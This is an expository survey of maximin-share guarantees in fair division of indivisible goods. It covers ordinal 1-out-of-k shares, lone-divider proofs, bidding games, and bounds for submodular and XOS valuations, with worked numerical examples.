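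The barrier comes from the problem of dividing 3n numbers into n triples with equal sums. Each number becomes the size of a good worth 1, and the budget is the required sum. The share is 3 if the triples exist and at most 2 if they do not, so an approximation better than 2/3 would be enough to decide whether they exist. Hummel's proof of the 1/2 guarantee requires an MMS partition from each divider, so it does not directly give a fast algorithm. A polynomial-time version, in which each divider builds her bundles from the remaining goods without finding an MMS partition, guarantees 2/5.

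## What if the share is computed with more bundles than agents?

An arbitrator can promise each of n additive agents her full 1-out-of-k share, for some k above n, instead of a fraction of her maximin share. To compute this share, the agent imagines dividing the goods into k bundles, even though only n agents will receive goods. The share never rises as k grows, so the aim is to find the smallest k for which the promise can always be kept. Researchers call this promise the ordinal relaxation and the promise of a fraction the multiplicative relaxation.

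For three agents, there is always an allocation that gives each agent at least their maximin share computed with k = 4 bundles. The largest fraction of the ordinary three-bundle share known to be guaranteed is 11/12. The table shows the value of these two guarantees to three different agents, each in a group of three.

| Values of the goods | 1-out-of-3 share | 11/12 of that share | 1-out-of-4 share |
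|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 | 7 | 6.42 | 5 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 6.42 | 7 |
| 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 6.42 | 0 |

The agent with six goods does better under the fraction. Her bundles have whole-number values, so if she is guaranteed at least 6.42 she gets the full 7, whereas under the ordinal promise the arbitrator can give her only the good worth 5. The ordinal promise equals the full share when there are four equal goods, but it is worth nothing when there are three, because one of the four bundles must be empty. Feige and Grinberg (2026), in *Almost-MMS allocations with small agent redundancy*, note that the 1-out-of-n share can exceed the 1-out-of-(n + 1) share by an unbounded ratio.

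With n agents and many small goods of similar value, the 1-out-of-k share is close to n/k of the usual maximin share. That is about 75 percent for three agents and k = 4, but about 99 percent for 100 agents if k = 101 is enough.

### Rankings instead of amounts

The ordinal guarantee is less sensitive to small errors in the values than a guarantee of 3/4 of the maximin share. In an example by Hosseini, Searns and Segal-Halevi (2021), in *Ordinal Maximin Share Approximation for Goods*, one of three agents values four goods at 30, 39, 40 and 41. Her maximin share is 40, so the good worth 30 meets the 3/4 guarantee. If she revises the third value from 40 to 40.4, her share rises to 40.4 and 3/4 of it to 30.3. The good worth 30 no longer meets the 3/4 guarantee, although its value and her ranking of the bundles are unchanged. Her 1-out-of-4 share is 30 before and after the revision, and the same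 bundles meet it.

Whether a bundle meets an agent's 1-out-of-k guarantee depends only on how she ranks bundles. Her best partition divides the goods into k bundles so that she likes the worst one as much as possible, and a bundle meets the guarantee if she likes it at least as much as that worst one. The guarantee therefore still holds after any increasing transformation of her values, such as squaring the value of every bundle.

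Even when every agent gets a high fraction of their maximin share, very few may get all of it. Hosseini and Searns showed that for every n, there is an instance in which every allocation with the largest possible α gives at most four agents their full share.

The ordinal promise, in contrast, is equivalent to full shares for part of a larger group. In *Improving Approximation Guarantees for Maximin Share*, Akrami, Garg and colleagues (2023) prove that n agents can always get their 1-out-of-k shares exactly when, in every group of k agents, any n chosen in advance can get their full maximin shares while the others get nothing. In a group of k, each agent's maximin share is her 1-out-of-k share, so it is enough to divide the goods among the chosen n and ignore the rest. Conversely, n agents can be treated as the chosen members of a group of k by adding k − n imaginary agents who get nothing.

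### A proof for 2n − 2 bundles

When Budish introduced the maximin share, he proposed k = n + 1 bundles and gave a mechanism that achieves this share if the arbitrator can add a small number of goods. *Envy-free Matchings in Bipartite Graphs and their Applications to Fair Division* (Aigner-Horev and Segal-Halevi, 2019) gave the first general bound without extra goods, k = 2n − 2. It uses the lone-divider method, which Harold Kuhn developed for cakes in 1967 and which also gives the guarantee of 1/2 for hereditary set systems.

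Again, one waiting agent, the divider, makes a bundle acceptable to each agent still waiting, and the arbitrator hands out some of the bundles so that nobody left behind would have accepted any of them. To do this, the arbitrator checks whether any group of waiting agents together accepts fewer bundles than it has members. If no group does, Hall's theorem guarantees that everyone can get a different bundle they accept. Otherwise, the arbitrator sets aside the group with the largest shortfall, along with every bundle its members accept. Everyone else can then get a different acceptable bundle from the rest, because if some of them were also short of bundles, adding them to the first group would give a larger shortfall. The divider accepts every bundle, so she is never in the group set aside, and at least one agent leaves in each round.

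The method succeeds if every later divider can still make enough bundles. We can scale a divider's 1-out-of-(2n − 2) share to 1 and, if necessary, lower the values of some goods so that each of her 2n − 2 bundles is worth exactly 1. Suppose j ≥ 1 bundles have already been given away. She refused them all, so each was worth less than 1 to her, and the goods left in her original bundles are worth more than 2n − 2 − j in total.

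She tips these remnants one after another into a bag until it is worth at least 1, then starts a new bag. No remnant is worth more than 1, so a full bag is worth less than 2. If she fills s bags and has less than 1 left over, then

2s + 1 > 2n − 2 − j.

Both sides are whole numbers, so 2s ≥ 2n − 2 − j. For j = 1 this gives s ≥ n − 1, because s is a whole number, and for larger j it gives s ≥ n − 1 − j/2 ≥ n − j. So she can serve all n − j waiting agents. In the first round, when all the goods remain, she merges her 2n − 2 bundles into n.

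For three agents, 2n − 2 is 4. Procaccia and Wang had already announced an algorithm for that case in 2014 without publishing it.

### One large good in each bundle

The plain method can fail with one bundle fewer. Take four agents and k = 5, and suppose one agent values five goods at 0.9 each and five at 0.1 each. Her 1-out-of-5 share is 1, because she can pair each large good with a small one. The first divider might put all five small goods in one bundle, which this agent values at only 0.5, and someone else might take it. She and two others then have to share the five large goods, from which she can make only two bundles worth at least 1 to her.

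Hosseini and colleagues removed this weakness and proved that ⌊3n/2⌋ bundles suffice, after Hosseini and Searns had reached ⌈3n/2⌉ by another route. The later method first makes the instance ordered, then requires every bundle to contain exactly one of the n best goods. In the example, a bundle she refuses can now contain only one large good, which leaves her four large and five small goods, enough for three pairs.

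Suppose n is even and no bundles have been given away yet. The goods are worth 3n/2 in total to the divider, and she needs n bundles worth at least 1 each, so the bundles can exceed 1 by 1/2 on average. She starts each bundle with one of the n best goods and adds others until it is worth at least 1. If those others are worth at most 1/2 each, no bundle exceeds 1 by more than 1/2.

The harder case has more than n goods worth over 1/2. No bundle in her MMS partition contains two of them, so there are at most 3n/2 such goods, and at most n/2 of them are not among the n best. She pairs these with some of the n best goods. The pairs may overshoot by more than 1/2, but pairing them leaves the small goods that were bundled with them in her partition available. She uses those small goods to complete the remaining bags more precisely, which brings the average back down.

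Akrami and colleagues lowered the bound to 4⌈n/3⌉. Their algorithm starts n bags with two goods each and fills the bags one by one. It resembles earlier algorithms that guarantee 3/4 of the share, but the proof cannot use reductions. With more bundles than agents, the goods ranked n and n + 1 may come from two different bundles of an agent who is still waiting for a bag, so giving them away can spoil both bundles.

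| Agents | 2n − 2 | ⌊3n/2⌋ | 4⌈n/3⌉ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 6 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 12 | 22 | 18 | 16 |
| 100 | 198 | 150 | 136 |

An agent's share can also include more than one bundle. Her ℓ-out-of-k share is the most she can secure by dividing the goods into k bundles and receiving the ℓ she likes least. Hosseini and colleagues guarantee every agent this share whenever k is at least ⌊(ℓ + ½)n⌋. For three agents, k can be 4 when ℓ = 1 and 7 when ℓ = 2. If they divide seven goods worth 1 each, the 1-out-of-4 share is 1 and the 2-out-of-7 share is 2. With very many similar goods, the guarantee approaches 2ℓ/(2ℓ + 1) of the maximin share, or 4/5 for ℓ = 2. In simulations with random values and 4 to 20 agents, this guarantee exceeded the best fraction of the maximin share proved at the time, 3/4 + 1/(12n), for every ℓ of at least 2 once there were about twenty goods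 per agent.

### Five bundles for four agents

For four agents, k = 4 can fail and k = 6 always works, so these bounds left only k = 5 undecided. *1-out-of-5 Maximin-Share Allocations Always Exist for Four Agents* (Schwerdtfeger, 2026) gives a Lean-checked proof that five bundles suffice. The proof keeps the rule that each bundle contains exactly one of the four best goods.

For the later rounds, suppose shares are scaled to 1 and each of the divider's five bundles is worth exactly 1. Take any two goods outside the best four. Together with the best four they make six goods in five bundles, so some bundle contains two of the six. That pair is worth at most 1, and the two goods outside the best four are worth no more than that pair. If one bundle has gone, more than 4 remains for three agents. Filling two bags uses at most 2 plus the last good added to each, which is at most 3 in total, so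 more than 1 remains for the third agent.

The first division is harder. If the fourth-best good is worth at most 1/3, three bags overshoot by at most 1/3 each and leave at least 1 for the last. If it is worth more than 1/3, no bundle in the divider's partition can contain three of the best four goods. The difficult case is when two of these goods are in one bundle and the other two are in another.

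Suppose her values are scaled so that her share is 12, and her bundles are {7, 5}, {7, 5} and three copies of {4, 4, 4}. She must put the four best goods in separate bundles, so each 7 needs 5 more in value and each 5 needs 7 more. One {4, 4, 4} has the right total value for one 7 and one 5, but she cannot split it into 5 and 7. The closest split is 4 and 8, which leaves the bundle with the 7 short by 1. The same happens when she splits the second {4, 4, 4} between the other 7 and 5. The goods in the third {4, 4, 4} cover both shortfalls, and the final bundles are {7, 4, 4}, {5, 4, 4}, {5, 4, 4} and {7, 4, 4, 4}, worth 15, 13, 13 and 19.

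In general, each cut misses by at most half the value of the fourth-best good, which is worth at most 1/2, so one spare bundle can cover both errors. With more agents, several bundles may contain two of the best goods, and Schwerdtfeger notes that this repair alone is no longer enough.

### Large groups

The number of extra bundles, as a fraction of n, can shrink to zero as n grows. Ezra and Garbuz reduced the number to order √(n log n), and Feige and Grinberg later reduced it to order (log n)². The equivalence for larger groups then implies that all but about (log n)² of n agents can always get their full maximin shares.

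A simpler result in the same paper shows the main idea. In an ordered instance, an agent is still satisfied if goods in one of her MMS bundles are replaced with better ones. So if each agent picks one of her MMS bundles, the picks can be turned into an allocation even if they overlap, as long as, for every r, they together contain at most r of the best r goods, counting repeats.

If each of n agents picked 1/n of each of her n bundles, the picked fractions of every good would add up to exactly one, so these conditions would hold. Linear programming turns the fractional picks into whole bundles in about log n rounds. Each round violates the conditions by a limited amount, which the arbitrator corrects by leaving out some agents. If every good is worth at least 1/q of each agent's share, all but order q² log n agents get at least 1 − 1/q of their shares. The theorem about full shares uses essentially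 the same techniques, but its constant is unspecified, so the bounds in the table remain more useful for small groups.

A lottery can combine the ordinal guarantee with fairness on average. *Best-of-Many-Worlds MMS Allocation for Chores with Sublinear Disposals* (2026) cites one by Ezra and Garbuz that gives each agent at least her proportional share in expectation and her 1-out-of-k share in every outcome, where k exceeds n by order n^(2/3)(log n)^(1/3).

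### Is one extra bundle always enough?

Nobody knows whether k = n + 1 suffices for every number n of agents with additive valuations. It does for three and four agents. No smaller k works for any n ≥ 3, because an exact MMS allocation may not exist.

One extra bundle is also enough if all but two agents have the same valuation, by a theorem of Aigner-Horev and Segal-Halevi. One of the identical agents first divides the goods into n bundles. At least n − 2 agents accept each bundle, and the matching can then serve at least n − 2 agents. If two agents are left, each values the bundles already given away at less than n − 2 times her share, so more than 3 of the original n + 1 shares' worth of goods remains. Filling a bag for one of them uses less than 2 shares' worth and leaves more than 1 for the other.

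The known counterexamples to exact MMS allocations do not come close to ruling out allocations that give every agent her 1-out-of-(n + 1) share. In the example with three agents and nine goods, everyone can get 39, while the 1-out-of-4 share is at most 120/4 = 30. In Ezra and Garbuz's example with four agents, everyone can get 20, while the 1-out-of-5 share is at most 84/5 = 16.8. Since every agent can always get at least 7/9 of her maximin share, a counterexample for n + 1 bundles must include an agent whose 1-out-of-(n + 1) share is more than 7/9 of her maximin share, and for the agent with six goods this ratio is only 5/7.

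In *Simultaneous Ordinal Maximin Share and Envy-Based Guarantees*, Akrami and Reichert (2026) show that for ordered instances, an allocation can satisfy the ordinal guarantee with k = ⌈3n/2⌉ while ensuring that no agent prefers another's bundle once any single good is removed from it. The result does not extend automatically to agents with different rankings, because converting the allocation back to the original instance preserves the share guarantee but not the envy guarantee.

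### Beyond additive valuations

All these bounds also hold for budget-additive agents, because a cap can make two bundles equally good but never reverses their order. For submodular valuations, Hosseini and colleagues prove that no k guarantees every agent their share, even with two agents. In their example, both agents rank the single goods in the same order, and replacing a good with a better one never makes a bundle worse.

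A simpler example is enough if the agents may want different combinations. For k = 3, nine goods form a three-by-three grid. The first agent gives a bundle one point for each good, plus nine points if it contains a complete row. A bundle with p points is worth 1 − 2⁻ᵖ to her. The second agent does the same with columns.

These valuations are submodular. Each added good adds at least one point, which reduces the gap between the bundle's value and 1 by at least half. A larger bundle's gap is therefore at most half that of any smaller bundle it contains. A good can increase the larger bundle's value by at most that bundle's gap, and it increases the smaller bundle's value by at least half the smaller bundle's gap, so it never adds more value to the larger bundle than to the smaller.

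The first agent can split the goods into three rows worth 12 points each, so her 1-out-of-3 share is at least 12. A bundle without a complete row has at most six goods and is worth at most 6 points, so she needs a complete row to get her share. Likewise, the second agent needs a complete column. Every row shares a good with every column, so the agents cannot both get their shares. The same argument works for any other k, using a grid with k rows and k columns and a bonus of k² points.

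The loss in value is small, however. If the first agent takes one row and the second takes the other six goods, the second gets 63/64, more than 98 percent of her 1-out-of-3 share.

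## What can be guaranteed under submodular valuations?

No number of extra bundles is enough to guarantee submodular agents their full shares, so an arbitrator can promise them only a fraction of the maximin share. The best fraction known for any number of agents is 10/27, or about 37 percent, which is less than half of the 7/9 that additive agents can always get. The known counterexamples rule out only fractions above 2/3, so better methods may still close much of this gap.

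### Why the additive methods fail

Bag filling works for additive agents because, when someone else takes a bundle, a waiting agent loses exactly what that bundle is worth to her. With diminishing returns, she can lose far more than that.

Suppose ten agents share 100 stamps, ten from each of ten countries, and 100 coins. One agent, the collector, values a bundle at the number of countries its stamps come from and places no value on coins. She can form ten bundles with one stamp from every country, so her maximin share is 10. The other nine agents value every stamp and every coin at 1, so each has a maximin share of 20.

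At a target of one half, the arbitrator puts stamps in the bag country by country. Once the bag holds all ten stamps from one country, it is worth 10 to each of the nine, and one of them takes it. The same bag is worth 1 to the collector, a tenth of her share. After nine bags, only one country's stamps remain, and they are also worth 1 to her. An additive agent with a share of 10 would value all the goods at 100 or more, so losing nine bundles worth 1 each would still leave at least 91. With n agents and n countries, the collector ends up with 1/n of her share. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods* notes that bag filling guarantees submodular agents no constant fraction of their shares.

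An envy-free allocation can have the same problem. *Simultaneous EF1 and approximate MMS allocations for submodular valuations* (Feige and Fine, 2026) gives an example much like this one, in which each of the other agents wants stamps from only one country. If every agent gets all the stamps of one country, nobody envies anyone, but the collector again gets only about 1/n of her maximin share.

The step to ordered instances also fails. It works for additive valuations because an agent never loses by exchanging a good for one she ranks at least as high. In the example of three books covering four topics, the agent ranks b and c equally because each covers two topics, but exchanging c for b reduces the bundle ac from four topics to three. The reductions that offer two or more goods at fixed ranks depend on the same kind of exchange, but giving away a single good is still a valid reduction.

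### From 1/10 to 10/27

*Approximation Algorithms for Maximin Fair Division* gave the first guarantee of a constant fraction of the maximin share for submodular agents. Later papers cite this fraction as 1/10, or as about 0.21 for the 2020 journal version, which lets the agents take turns. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods* raised the fraction to 1/3, and *On fair allocation of indivisible goods to submodular agents* (Ben Uziahu and Feige, 2023) raised it to 10/27.

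The best known fraction still appears to be 10/27, the figure Li and Sun gave in November 2026. *Cycle Cancellation for Submodular Fractional Allocations and Applications* (2025) guarantees ½(1 − 1/e), about 0.316, which is lower but comes from simpler algorithms.

### One third by moving single goods

The proof for 1/3 first scales every agent's maximin share to 1. It then applies the only reduction that still works under submodular valuations: as long as some agent values a single good at 1/3 or more, she takes it and leaves. The n agents who remain each value every remaining good at less than 1/3.

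The arbitrator now caps each agent's value at 2/3 and adds up the capped values. Starting from any allocation, she moves one good at a time from one agent to another whenever the move raises this total. The process must end because there are finitely many allocations. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods* shows that every agent then has goods worth at least 1/3 to them.

Suppose instead that some agent holds a bundle A worth less than 1/3 to her. Let P be any bundle in her MMS partition. A and P together are worth at least 1, so adding P to A would gain her more than 2/3. By diminishing returns, the gains from adding each good in P to A separately also sum to more than 2/3. Over all n bundles of her partition, these gains sum to more than 2n/3. The cap does not reduce them, because A plus any one more good is worth less than 2/3.

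We now bound what the other agents would lose. A good contributes least when it is the last to join a bundle, so if we remove each good from an owner's full bundle, putting it back before removing the next, the losses sum to at most the capped value of that bundle, which is at most 2/3. Across all n − 1 other agents, the losses sum to at most 2(n − 1)/3. This is less than the sum of the gains, so for at least one good the gain exceeds the loss. Moving that good would raise the total, which contradicts the assumption that no move helps.

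Without the cap, an owner could hold goods worth many times her share, and the losses could outweigh the gains. A cap below 2/3 could cut off part of the poorer agent's gain.

The method works for the stamp collector. When all her stamps are from one country, she has 1/10 of her share. Each stamp she receives from a new country adds another 1/10 and lowers its previous owner's value by at most 1/20. After three such moves she has 4/10, which is above the target.

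The same argument can also give a larger guarantee. With a target of ρ and a cap of 2ρ, the argument works whenever n(1 − ρ) ≥ 2(n − 1)ρ, so every agent can get n/(3n − 2) of her share. This fraction is 1/2 for two agents and 3/7 for three, and it approaches 1/3 as n grows.

To run this in polynomial time, the arbitrator must work without knowing the shares. She could approximate additive agents' shares as closely as she liked, but Ben Uziahu and Feige explain that it is NP-hard to approximate a submodular agent's share within any factor better than 1 − 1/e, about 0.632. The algorithm therefore starts with high estimates and lowers them step by step, much like the algorithm for 7/9.

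If all the agents have the same submodular valuation, they can always get their full shares, but the arbitrator still has to find an allocation that achieves this. *Submodular Max-Min Allocation under Identical Valuations* (Boehmer, 2026) gives a fast algorithm that guarantees every agent 2/5 of their share. The algorithm gives each agent one of the n most valuable goods, then repeatedly makes the assignment that adds the most value, skipping agents who have already reached 2/5.

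### A bidding game

Ben Uziahu and Feige use a game that Babaioff, Ezra and Feige introduced in *Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements* (2021). Each agent gets a budget of play money, which is worth nothing outside the game. In each round the agents bid, and the highest bidder pays her bid and takes one remaining good of her choice. The arbitrator can simulate the game from the agents' valuations.

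Let each budget be 1, and scale an agent's valuation so that her share is 1. In each round, she finds the good that would add the most value to what she already holds. She bids 3/2 times that added value, or all her remaining money if she has less. This guarantees her 1/3 of her share, whatever the others do.

The agent bids her whole budget as long as some good is worth more than 2/3 to her. A rival can win one of these rounds only by spending a whole budget on one good, which hurts her no more than a valid reduction would.

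Once those goods are gone, she pays 3/2 for each unit of value, so by the time she has spent half her money she holds at least 1/3. Until then she can always afford her intended bid, so a rival who takes a good pays at least 3/2 times what it would have added to her bundle. The rivals together have n − 1, so the goods they take would have added at most 2(n − 1)/3. At least one bundle of her MMS partition has therefore lost less than 2/3 in this way. What remains of that bundle, together with the goods she already holds, is worth more than 1/3, and she can buy the remaining goods when the rivals run out of money.

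### Unequal entitlements

The game also suits agents who are entitled to different amounts. Ben Uziahu and Feige give the example of the draft in which American basketball teams pick new players. Weaker teams have a stronger claim and pick earlier. A team also probably values two players for the same position at less than the sum of their separate values.

In the game, an agent entitled to a fraction b of the goods gets a fraction b of the money. The maximin share treats all agents alike, so Ben Uziahu and Feige use the AnyPrice share instead, computed with a budget of a fraction b of the total price, rather than 1/n.

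The proof then replaces the MMS partition with a weighted list of bundles, each worth at least her AnyPrice share. The weights add up to 1, and the bundles containing any one good have a total weight of at most b. If other agents take goods that together would have added x to the value of what she holds, the weighted average loss across the bundles is at most b · x. The rest of the argument is the same as before, and it guarantees her 1/(3 − 2b) of her AnyPrice share. An agent entitled to half of everything gets at least half of that share, and every agent gets more than a third. With n equally entitled agents, b is 1/n and the guarantee is again n/(3n − 2), now of the AnyPrice share, which can be higher than the maximin share.

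Each agent's guarantee depends only on her own bids, so agents with different kinds of valuations can take part in the same bidding game. In a version where the winner may buy several goods at the price she bid, a submodular agent can secure 1/3 of her AnyPrice share, an additive agent 3/5, and a unit-demand agent the full share.

### How the game reaches 10/27

For agents with equal claims, Ben Uziahu and Feige add a rule that an agent leaves once she has spent a fraction ρ of her budget. This rule makes an agent's rivals stop buying sooner. With budgets and shares again scaled to 1, the agent bids exactly the value that the best remaining good would add, so spending ρ gives her a value of at least ρ.

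Suppose the agent finishes with less than ρ. A rival who took only one good did her no harm, for the same reason as before. A rival who took two goods had spent less than ρ before buying the second. Since the agent's own bids never rise, each good would have added at most ρ to what she holds, so the two would have added at most 2ρ. A rival who took three goods spent less than ρ on the first two together, so the third would have added at most ρ/2, and all three at most 3ρ/2. A rival who took more than three goods did even less harm.

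At most half of the agents can cause the full loss of 2ρ. If more than n/2 rivals took two goods each, they would hold more than n goods, so two of those goods would come from the same bundle of her MMS partition. The proof can then treat both as taken by one rival and remove that rival along with the bundle. The average bundle therefore loses less than 2ρ/2 + (3ρ/2)/2 = 7ρ/4. Adding the ρ she holds gives 11ρ/4, which is 1 when ρ is 4/11. At that target, some bundle would still contain a good worth buying, so she could not have finished below the target.

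This estimate is too pessimistic. It involves only 5n/2 goods, so some bundle loses at most two of them. Those two are worth at most ρ and ρ/2, so this pattern alone would allow a target of 2/5. The rivals do more harm if they take three goods from every bundle, as in the next table.

| Fraction of agents | Goods each one takes | Value each good would have added | Goods taken per MMS bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
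| 1/2 | 2 | ρ | 1 |
| 1/3 | 3 | ρ/2 | 1 |
| 1/6 | 6 | ρ/5 | 1 |

Each bundle then loses ρ + ρ/2 + ρ/5 = 17ρ/10. Adding the agent's own ρ gives 27ρ/10, which equals 1 when ρ = 10/27. Ben Uziahu and Feige prove with a system of inequalities that no other pattern is worse. They also construct games in which this bidding strategy secures at most about 0.3716, barely above 10/27, so a much better guarantee needs a different strategy or method.

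### Upper limits for small groups

For two agents with submodular valuations, at most 2/3 of the maximin share can be guaranteed, and ideas from *Fair and Truthful Allocations Under Leveled Valuations* (Christodoulou and Christoforidis, 2024) show that this is always achievable. For three agents, the best known upper bound was 3/4, from the square of four goods and its extensions, until Christodoulou and colleagues lowered it to 2/3 with a six-good example. It has three small goods, g₁, g₂ and g₃, and three large ones, G₁, G₂ and G₃. The first two agents have the same valuation, and the third differs only in which small good she wants with each large one. The table triples the original values.

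| Bundle | First two agents | Third agent |
|---|---|---|
| One small good | 1 | 1 |
| One large good | 2 | 2 |
| Two small goods | 2 | 2 |
| Two large goods | 3 | 3 |
| g₁G₁, g₂G₂ or g₃G₃ | 3 | 2 |
| g₂G₁, g₃G₂ or g₁G₃ | 2 | 3 |
| g₃G₁, g₁G₂ or g₂G₃ | 2 | 2 |

The three small goods together are worth 3, and so is any bundle of four or more goods. Any other bundle of three goods is worth as much as its most valuable pair. Every agent can split the goods into three pairs worth 3 each, so every maximin share is 3.

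To get more than 2, an agent needs at least two goods, so each of the three must get exactly two. If one agent takes two large goods, only one is left for the other two agents, so one of them gets two small goods, worth 2 together. Each agent therefore needs a small and a large good that she values at 3 as a pair. Once the first two agents have taken two of their three such pairs, only the third pair remains, and the third agent values it at only 2. So some agent gets at most 2/3 of her share.

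The example extends to four agents if we add an agent with the third agent's valuation and a good that is worth 3 by itself to everyone, with no bundle worth more than 3. Whoever gets the new good, the other three agents include both kinds of valuation and must share the original six goods, so the same argument leaves one of them with a value of at most 2.

| Submodular agents | Fraction always possible | No guarantee can exceed |
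|---|---|---|
| Two | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Three or four | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Any number | 10/27 | 2/3 |

The fraction of 1/2 for three or four agents comes from a theorem by Christodoulou and colleagues that covers all subadditive valuations. The limit of 3/4 still applies to larger groups of any size.

### Limiting envy at the same time

An allocation is envy-free up to one good (EF1) if any agent who prefers another agent's bundle would stop preferring it after some single good was removed from it. Feige and Fine prove that when agents have submodular valuations, there is always an EF1 allocation that gives each agent at least 0.142 of her maximin share. The best earlier guarantee for EF1 allocations was 1/n of the share.

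The procedure starts with each agent in turn picking her favorite remaining good. The other goods then arrive in random order, and each goes to an agent whom nobody envies. If everyone is envied, some agents must envy one another in a circle, and they pass their bundles around it until there is an agent whom nobody envies. Nobody envied the recipient before she got the new good, so removing it would end any new envy of her. The random order protects agents like the stamp collector, because the others are very unlikely to end up with bundles that each come from a single country.

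To estimate what an agent gets, Feige and Fine add up her values for all n agents' bundles. If we leave aside bundles that start with a good worth a large part of her share, limited envy means that she values no bundle at more than twice her own. So if the n bundles are worth at least 2αn to her in total, her own is worth at least α.

Consider a bundle of k goods from her MMS partition, with her share scaled to 1. When r of these goods have yet to arrive, they are worth at least r/k to her on average. If the next one joins a bundle worth less than α, it adds at least (r/k − α)/r = 1/k − α/r on average. Summing these amounts while they are positive gives at least

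1 − α − α · ln(1/α),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is at least 2α as long as α is no more than about 0.2219, so each agent can expect that fraction of her share. The fraction falls to 0.142 because a single outcome has to satisfy all the agents at once.

### Narrower classes

Some classes of submodular valuations allow guarantees much higher than 10/27 of the maximin share. Agents with matroid-rank valuations can always get their full maximin share, and those with budget-additive valuations can get 7/9 of it.

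Separable piecewise-linear concave valuations apply to goods that come in several copies. Each extra copy adds no more value than the one before, and the values of different types of good add up. For example, a household might value a first bicycle at 5, a second at 2 and a third at nothing, whatever else it owns. If every good is its own type, the valuation is additive. Christodoulou and colleagues cite a proof that agents with these valuations can always get half of their maximin shares.

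Christodoulou and Christoforidis study leveled valuations, under which an agent prefers any bundle with more goods to any bundle with fewer. If the valuations are also submodular, every agent can get 2/3 of her maximin share (MMS). With m goods and n agents, at least one bundle in an agent's MMS partition contains at most m/n goods, so any bundle with more than m/n goods gives her more than her full share. The hard part is satisfying the agents who receive m/n goods or fewer.

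## What can be guaranteed under XOS valuations?

The proof that agents with submodular valuations can each get 1/3 of their shares moves one good at a time. It relies on diminishing returns. An agent's gains from adding each good in a bundle separately sum to at least her gain from adding the whole bundle. XOS valuations need not have this property. In the XOS version of the square of four goods, suppose the agent who wants a row holds only a. Adding c or d alone doesn't raise her value, but adding both raises it from 1 to 2.

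The bidding game guarantees submodular agents 10/27 of their maximin shares, but Feige and Grinberg (2025) prove in *Fair allocations with subadditive and XOS valuations* that no bidding strategy secures an XOS agent a constant fraction of her share, even if a winner may buy several goods at once. With m goods, the best fraction a strategy can secure is about log log m / log m.

### A limit on losses

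For an XOS valuation v and any bundle S, let a be the additive clause that gives S its value. This supporting function satisfies a(S) = v(S) and a(T) ≤ v(T) for every subset T of S.

Removing a piece B from S leaves a bundle worth at least a(S) − a(B), so the agent loses at most a(B). If several disjoint pieces are each removed separately from the full bundle S, the pieces' values under a add up to at most a(S), so the losses add up to at most v(S).

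*Randomized and Deterministic Maximin-share Approximations for Fractionally Subadditive Valuations* (Akrami, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two clauses and five goods. The last line of the table shows the agent's loss when a single good is missing.

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | b₄ | b₅ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clause | 2 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| Second clause | 5 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 24 |
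| Loss without this good | 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 23 |

The bundle is worth 24, and the second clause is its supporting function. Without b₃, the second clause gives 15 but the first gives 16, so the agent loses 8 instead of 9. The five losses add up to 23, within the limit of 24.

With subadditive valuations, unlike XOS ones, the losses from removing each good separately can add up to more than the value of the whole bundle. For example, if three goods are worth 2 together and any one or two of them are worth 1, removing any single good lowers the value by 1, so the three losses add up to 3.

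### The first constant, 1/5

*Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods* proved the first constant guarantee for XOS agents, 1/5 of the maximin share, by capping values as in the submodular case. If every share is scaled to 5, the target is 1. The arbitrator first gives single goods to agents who value them at 1 or more, which is a valid reduction. She then caps each remaining agent's value at 2 and chooses an allocation with the highest total capped value.

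Suppose one of the n remaining agents has value less than 1. She can cut each bundle of her MMS partition into two pieces, measuring value by the bundle's supporting function. She adds goods to the first piece until it is worth at least 2. The last good adds less than 1, so the first piece is worth less than 3 and more than 2 remains for the second. Either piece would lift her to the cap, a gain of more than 1, so her gains over all 2n pieces add up to more than 2n.

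Capping an XOS valuation leaves it XOS, so the limit on losses applies to capped values too. Each of the other n − 1 agents has a capped value of at most 2, so their losses over the 2n disjoint pieces add up to at most 2(n − 1). At least one transfer would therefore raise the total, which contradicts the arbitrator's choice of an allocation with the highest total.

### Cutting bundles more precisely

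Some value is lost because of the last good in the first piece. If she could cut every bundle exactly in half, the same argument would work with a cap of 1/2 and a target of 1/4. Akrami and colleagues came closer to an even cut by also giving away pairs and triples of goods that meet the target, which leaves only small goods to cut. They raised the guarantee from about 0.219, the previous best, to 3/13, or about 0.231.

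Each agent's maximin share is scaled to 13, with a target of 3 and a cap of 6. Once no single good, pair or triple is worth at least 3 to any remaining agent, every good in a bundle except the best two has a supporting value below 1. An agent can put those two goods in the first piece and add others until the piece reaches 6. The first piece is then worth less than 7, which leaves more than 6 for the second.

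Giving away pairs and triples is not a valid reduction, so the proof has to account for bundles that have lost goods. Each bundle in an agent's MMS partition starts with a weight of 1 and loses 1/3 for each good removed from it, down to a minimum of 0. An agent who leaves with two or three goods lowers the total weight by at most 1, so the total is always at least the number of remaining agents.

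| Goods lost | Value left | How she cuts the bundle | Total gain from the pieces | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | two pieces worth at least 6 each | more than 6 | 1 |
| 1 | more than 10 | first piece worth at least 4 and less than 5 | more than 4 | 2/3 |
| 2 | more than 7 | no cut | more than 3 | 1/3 |

The table shows the gains of an agent who has less than 3. Each gain is at least 6 times the bundle's weight, so with r agents left, her gains add up to more than 6r. The others can lose at most 6(r − 1) in total, so again some transfer would raise the highest possible total.

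Feige and Grinberg extended this algorithm to guarantee each agent 4/17, or about 0.235, of her maximin share. Their guarantee also holds for the AnyPrice share. When agents are identical, every allocation gives someone at most her maximin share, so for XOS valuations the AnyPrice share is at most 17/4 times the maximin share.

For agents with unequal entitlements, Feige and Grinberg guarantee each agent at least 1/6 of their AnyPrice share. The arbitrator can no longer start by giving away single valuable goods, because removing an agent with a small entitlement along with a valuable good can lower the other agents' AnyPrice shares.

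In 2026 the same two researchers raised the guarantee above 1/4 for large groups. According to Li and Sun, the guarantee exceeds 11/40 (0.275) when the group size n is large enough, and approaches about 0.2768 as n grows.

### Fractions, rounding and reserved goods

Li and Sun's guarantee of 5/16, or 0.3125, holds for every number of agents. Their algorithm splits most of the goods into fractions and then rounds the fractions to whole goods.

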